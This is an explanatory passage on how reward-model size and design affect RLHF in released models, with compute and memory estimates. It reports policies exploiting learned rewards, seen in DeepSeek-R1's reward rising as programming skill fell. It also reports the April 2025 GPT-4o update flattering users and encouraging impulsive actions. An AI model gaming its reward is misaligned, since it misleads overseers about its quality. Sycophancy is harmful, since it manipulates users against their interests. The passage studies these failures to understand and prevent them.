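| Checkable rewards with a judge | Correct answers or checking programs | Better overall results | Makes exploitation harder | Two model sizes, but the effect of judge size is unclear |
| Separate feature scores | 13 prompts per answer | Higher win rate at n = 16 on chat | Delays it | Partly; the larger scorer only up to n = 16 |

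## Reports from deployed systems, and what a larger preference model costs

A company that releases a model usually describes one final training procedure with one choice of preference model. The company's report can show that a preference model of that size was good enough to produce a usable policy, or that a particular failure can happen at that size. Showing what a larger or smaller one would have done requires a matched comparison. Companies also rarely publish the runs they abandoned, so the public record is biased towards choices that worked.

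### A small reward model for a very large policy

InstructGPT is the clearest published case of a developer rejecting a larger reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons but were unstable. OpenAI instead used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The largest policy was 29 times the size of the reward model, and labellers still preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time.

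In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of learning rates and led to "equally strong" policies. The appendix gives no figures for this, and the runs may not have gone far enough for size to matter. The small model also had little obvious room for improvement, since it predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another.

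Part of OpenAI's reasoning depended on PPO, where a larger reward model also meant a larger value model. That part doesn't apply to developers who use GRPO, which has no value model.

### Reward models built from the policy

Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model that lacks information the policy has could favour hallucinations. For example, if the policy generates a plausible but fictitious court ruling, a reward model without legal knowledge may score it highly for its confident detail.

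Meta found that larger reward models were more accurate for a given amount of data, and that accuracy was still rising after it had collected more than a million comparisons. Its researchers concluded that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better policy. But they judged reward models by accuracy, which later comparisons found to be only a weak predictor of PPO results once a reward model is reasonably good.

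The helpfulness reward model's accuracy also varied widely with the gap in quality between the two answers. It ranked 80.7% of pairs correctly when labellers had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when the difference was negligible. If training makes a policy's answers more alike in quality, the reward model will increasingly have to score pairs on which it does little better than chance.

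Meta relied on several precautions besides size:

- It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score took priority on risky prompts and whenever it fell below a threshold.
- It collected new comparisons every week using the latest policies, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers from a changed policy.
- Through the fourth version of the chat model, it used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several answers. It then added PPO, for 200 to 400 iterations with a KL penalty and early stopping.

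For Llama 3, Meta chose DPO over PPO. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta still used the reward model to select answers for rejection sampling, but no longer trained the policy against its scores with reinforcement learning, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit those scores.

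### DeepSeek's limits on learned rewards

DeepSeek has used some of the largest publicly described reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that started from the policy's fine-tuned checkpoints. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each reward, to make the rewards harder to exploit. DeepSeek used rules or tests instead of the reward model wherever they could check an answer.

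Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave their helpfulness reward model the same architecture as the policy, which has about 660 billion parameters, plus a layer that outputs a score. To produce the preference data, DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly preferred, and made the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset so that the reward model would be less likely to reward padding.

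Even so, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit them. In one example run, the reward rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. They therefore still needed to limit training against the reward model, although it was very large.

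The example is less clear as a case of over-optimisation. The reward model learned only from questions that did not require reasoning, and it scored the final answer without the reasoning before it. The policy could have lost programming skill while its ordinary chat answers were still improving. The run also had no smaller reward model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether size delayed the decline.

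The full stage, which also included rewards for correct answers, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6% and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the Arena-Hard gain may have come from the reward model and the benchmark's judge sharing criteria.

DeepSeek has since replaced separate reward models with the policy itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a generative judge that evaluates answers against rubrics on tasks that no program can check. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to write answers and to judge them. The judge is therefore as large as the policy, with 284 billion parameters in one of the series' two models and 1.6 trillion in the other.

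The report describes the scoring as highly robust and attributes this to the policy's reasoning ability. Testing that explanation would require a matched run with a separate reward model. The judge and the policy also share all their weights, which is a concern because reward models that share a pretrained base tend to make the same mistakes. If the policy has learned something false, the judge will probably accept it as true.

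### A small open reward model at the end of training

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. Their policy has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. They trained it with GRPO against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They put this stage last, after training on mathematics, code, instructions and tool use, to shorten the time the policy spent optimising a reward it could exploit. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia instead put RLHF before the mathematics and code stages, because RLHF improved later reasoning.

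The reward model worked only on some prompts. On HelpSteer3, a set of varied and complex requests, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with many constraints or tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met the requirements. Amazon's researchers settled on about 76,000 simpler prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset, and reduced the scores of overlong answers.

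With these restrictions, the win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. The instruction-following and mathematics benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. A larger reward model might have handled the prompts they rejected, since larger ones do much better on tests of knowledge, but the report includes no run with one.

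| Released model | Policy parameters | Preference model | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | One 6-billion reward model | PPO with a KL penalty |
| Llama 2-Chat | 7 to 70 billion | Two reward models, started from chat checkpoints | Rejection sampling, then up to 400 iterations of PPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 660 billion | Helpfulness reward model with the policy's architecture | Last 400 of 1,700 steps |
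| DeepSeek-V4 | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion | The policy itself, as a generative judge | Tasks that programs can't check |
| Rufus-Air | 106 billion | One 8-billion reward model | Last stage, 29 iterations |

Developers have succeeded with preference models much smaller than the policy and with ones as large as it. Several also kept the optimisation short. In Gao's experiments, a larger proxy reward model made little difference until the policy had moved far from its starting point, so success with a small reward model in a short run is weak evidence that the model would work in a long one.

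### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

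A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering answer 1, while the reward from user ratings gives the honest answer 1 and the flattering answer 3. The honest answer wins by 1.8 to 1.4 when the main reward has 80% of the weight, but the flattering answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6 when it has 60%.

A larger preference model would not fix a reward of this kind, because the problem is the gap between what people click on and what is good for them. If users tend to approve of flattery, a larger model trained on their ratings will predict that approval more accurately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, acknowledged that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

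The tests before release had the same weakness. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Votes on Chatbot Arena also record quick approval, so they could miss a similar fault in an experiment on preference-model size.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the user ratings from those of the other changes. It also did not publish training curves, so it is unclear whether the model got worse after a period of improvement, as in over-optimisation, or whether the new mixture of rewards favoured flattery from the start.

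### Compute for scoring answers

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, one multiplication and one addition, and about six to train on it. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy without a value model therefore takes about 16 billion operations to generate each answer token, 16 billion to calculate the token's probability under the reference policy, and 48 billion for the update, or 80 billion in total. The next table adds a reward model that processes each answer once.

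| Reward model | Billion operations added per answer token | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | About 1 | 81 | 1% |
| 8 billion | 16 | 96 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 144 | 224 | 180% |

Replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one, which is nine times as large, thus makes each step take about 2.3 times as much compute. These figures leave out the compute used to process the prompt and to train the reward model.

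The same method shows why OpenAI saved so much compute by using small reward and value models. For the 175-billion-parameter policy, generation, the reference policy and the update take about 1,750 billion operations per token. The 6-billion-parameter reward and value models add 60 billion. At 175 billion parameters each, they would have added 1,750 billion, doubling the compute needed to train the policy. The value model accounts for four fifths of that increase because it has to be trained along with the policy. Without a value model, a reward model as large as the policy adds only 20% to the policy's training compute.

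A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its compute depends on those active parameters. The Rufus-Air policy needs about 120 billion operations per token by this count, and its 8-billion-parameter reward model adds 13%. A 72-billion-parameter reward model that uses all its parameters for each token would more than double the 120 billion.

When a policy reasons before answering, a reward model adds proportionally less compute if it scores only the final answer, as DeepSeek's helpfulness model does. For example, if an 8-billion-parameter policy writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, scoring the answer with a 72-billion-parameter reward model adds 20% to the compute. Scoring the reasoning as well would add 180%.

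### Pairs and written verdicts

A reward model scores K answers to a prompt in K calls. A pairwise preference model takes K(K−1) calls to compare every pair in both orders, and each call reads two answers, so it reads every answer 2(K−1) times. The last three columns give billions of operations per answer token.

| Answers per prompt | Calls to score | Calls to compare | Reward model, 8 billion | Pairwise, 0.4 billion | Pairwise, 8 billion |
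|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 16 | 6.4 | 128 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | 16 | 24 | 480 |

With sixteen answers, a pairwise model the size of PairRM takes more compute to run than a reward model twenty times as large. The two take the same amount with eleven answers. Comparing each pair in only one order halves the compute but risks a bias towards one position. Comparing each answer with only a few others saves more, and Wu and colleagues got almost equally good results when they estimated win rates from two answers instead of five. The vector model of Zhang and colleagues avoids this extra compute because it processes each answer only once.

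Written reasoning can require more computation than extra parameters. The high-effort judge of Liu, Yu and colleagues had 8 billion parameters and generated 982 tokens on average. For a 500-token answer, reading the answer and generating that many tokens takes about 47 billion operations per answer token, three times as many as an 8-billion-parameter reward model uses. A majority vote over 32 such verdicts would take about 1,000 billion operations per answer token, seven times as many as a 72-billion-parameter reward model uses.

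Operation counts also understate the delay a judge adds. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but a judge has to write its reasoning one token at a time. The policy can't learn from an answer until the verdict arrives, so a long verdict can leave hardware idle unless the developer overlaps judging with other work.

### Memory

Tang and colleagues call their penalised self-play method, RSPO, parameter-efficient compared with SPPO using a stronger preference model. An 8-billion-parameter policy and PairRM have about 8.5 billion parameters together, while the same policy and an 8-billion-parameter vector preference model have 16 billion. This comparison counts stored weights, not compute. With five answers per prompt, PairRM's pairwise comparisons add 6.4 billion operations per answer token, and the larger preference model adds 16 billion. If every answer is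 used for training, the totals are about 86 billion operations per token with PairRM and 96 billion with the larger model, so PairRM's total is 10% lower.

The parameter count also overstates the difference in memory. Each frozen parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision. A parameter in training takes about 16 bytes, because training with the common Adam optimiser also requires storing a gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. The policy needs about 128 gigabytes and the frozen reference policy another 16, for a total of 144. Adding PairRM raises the total to about 145 gigabytes, an 8-billion-parameter preference model to 160, and a 72-billion-parameter one to 288. These totals exclude the working memory for processing text.

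Mixture-of-experts models save compute but not memory. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. A reward model of that design would need about half as many operations per token as a 72-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters. It would also need more than nine times the memory at the same precision, or about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.
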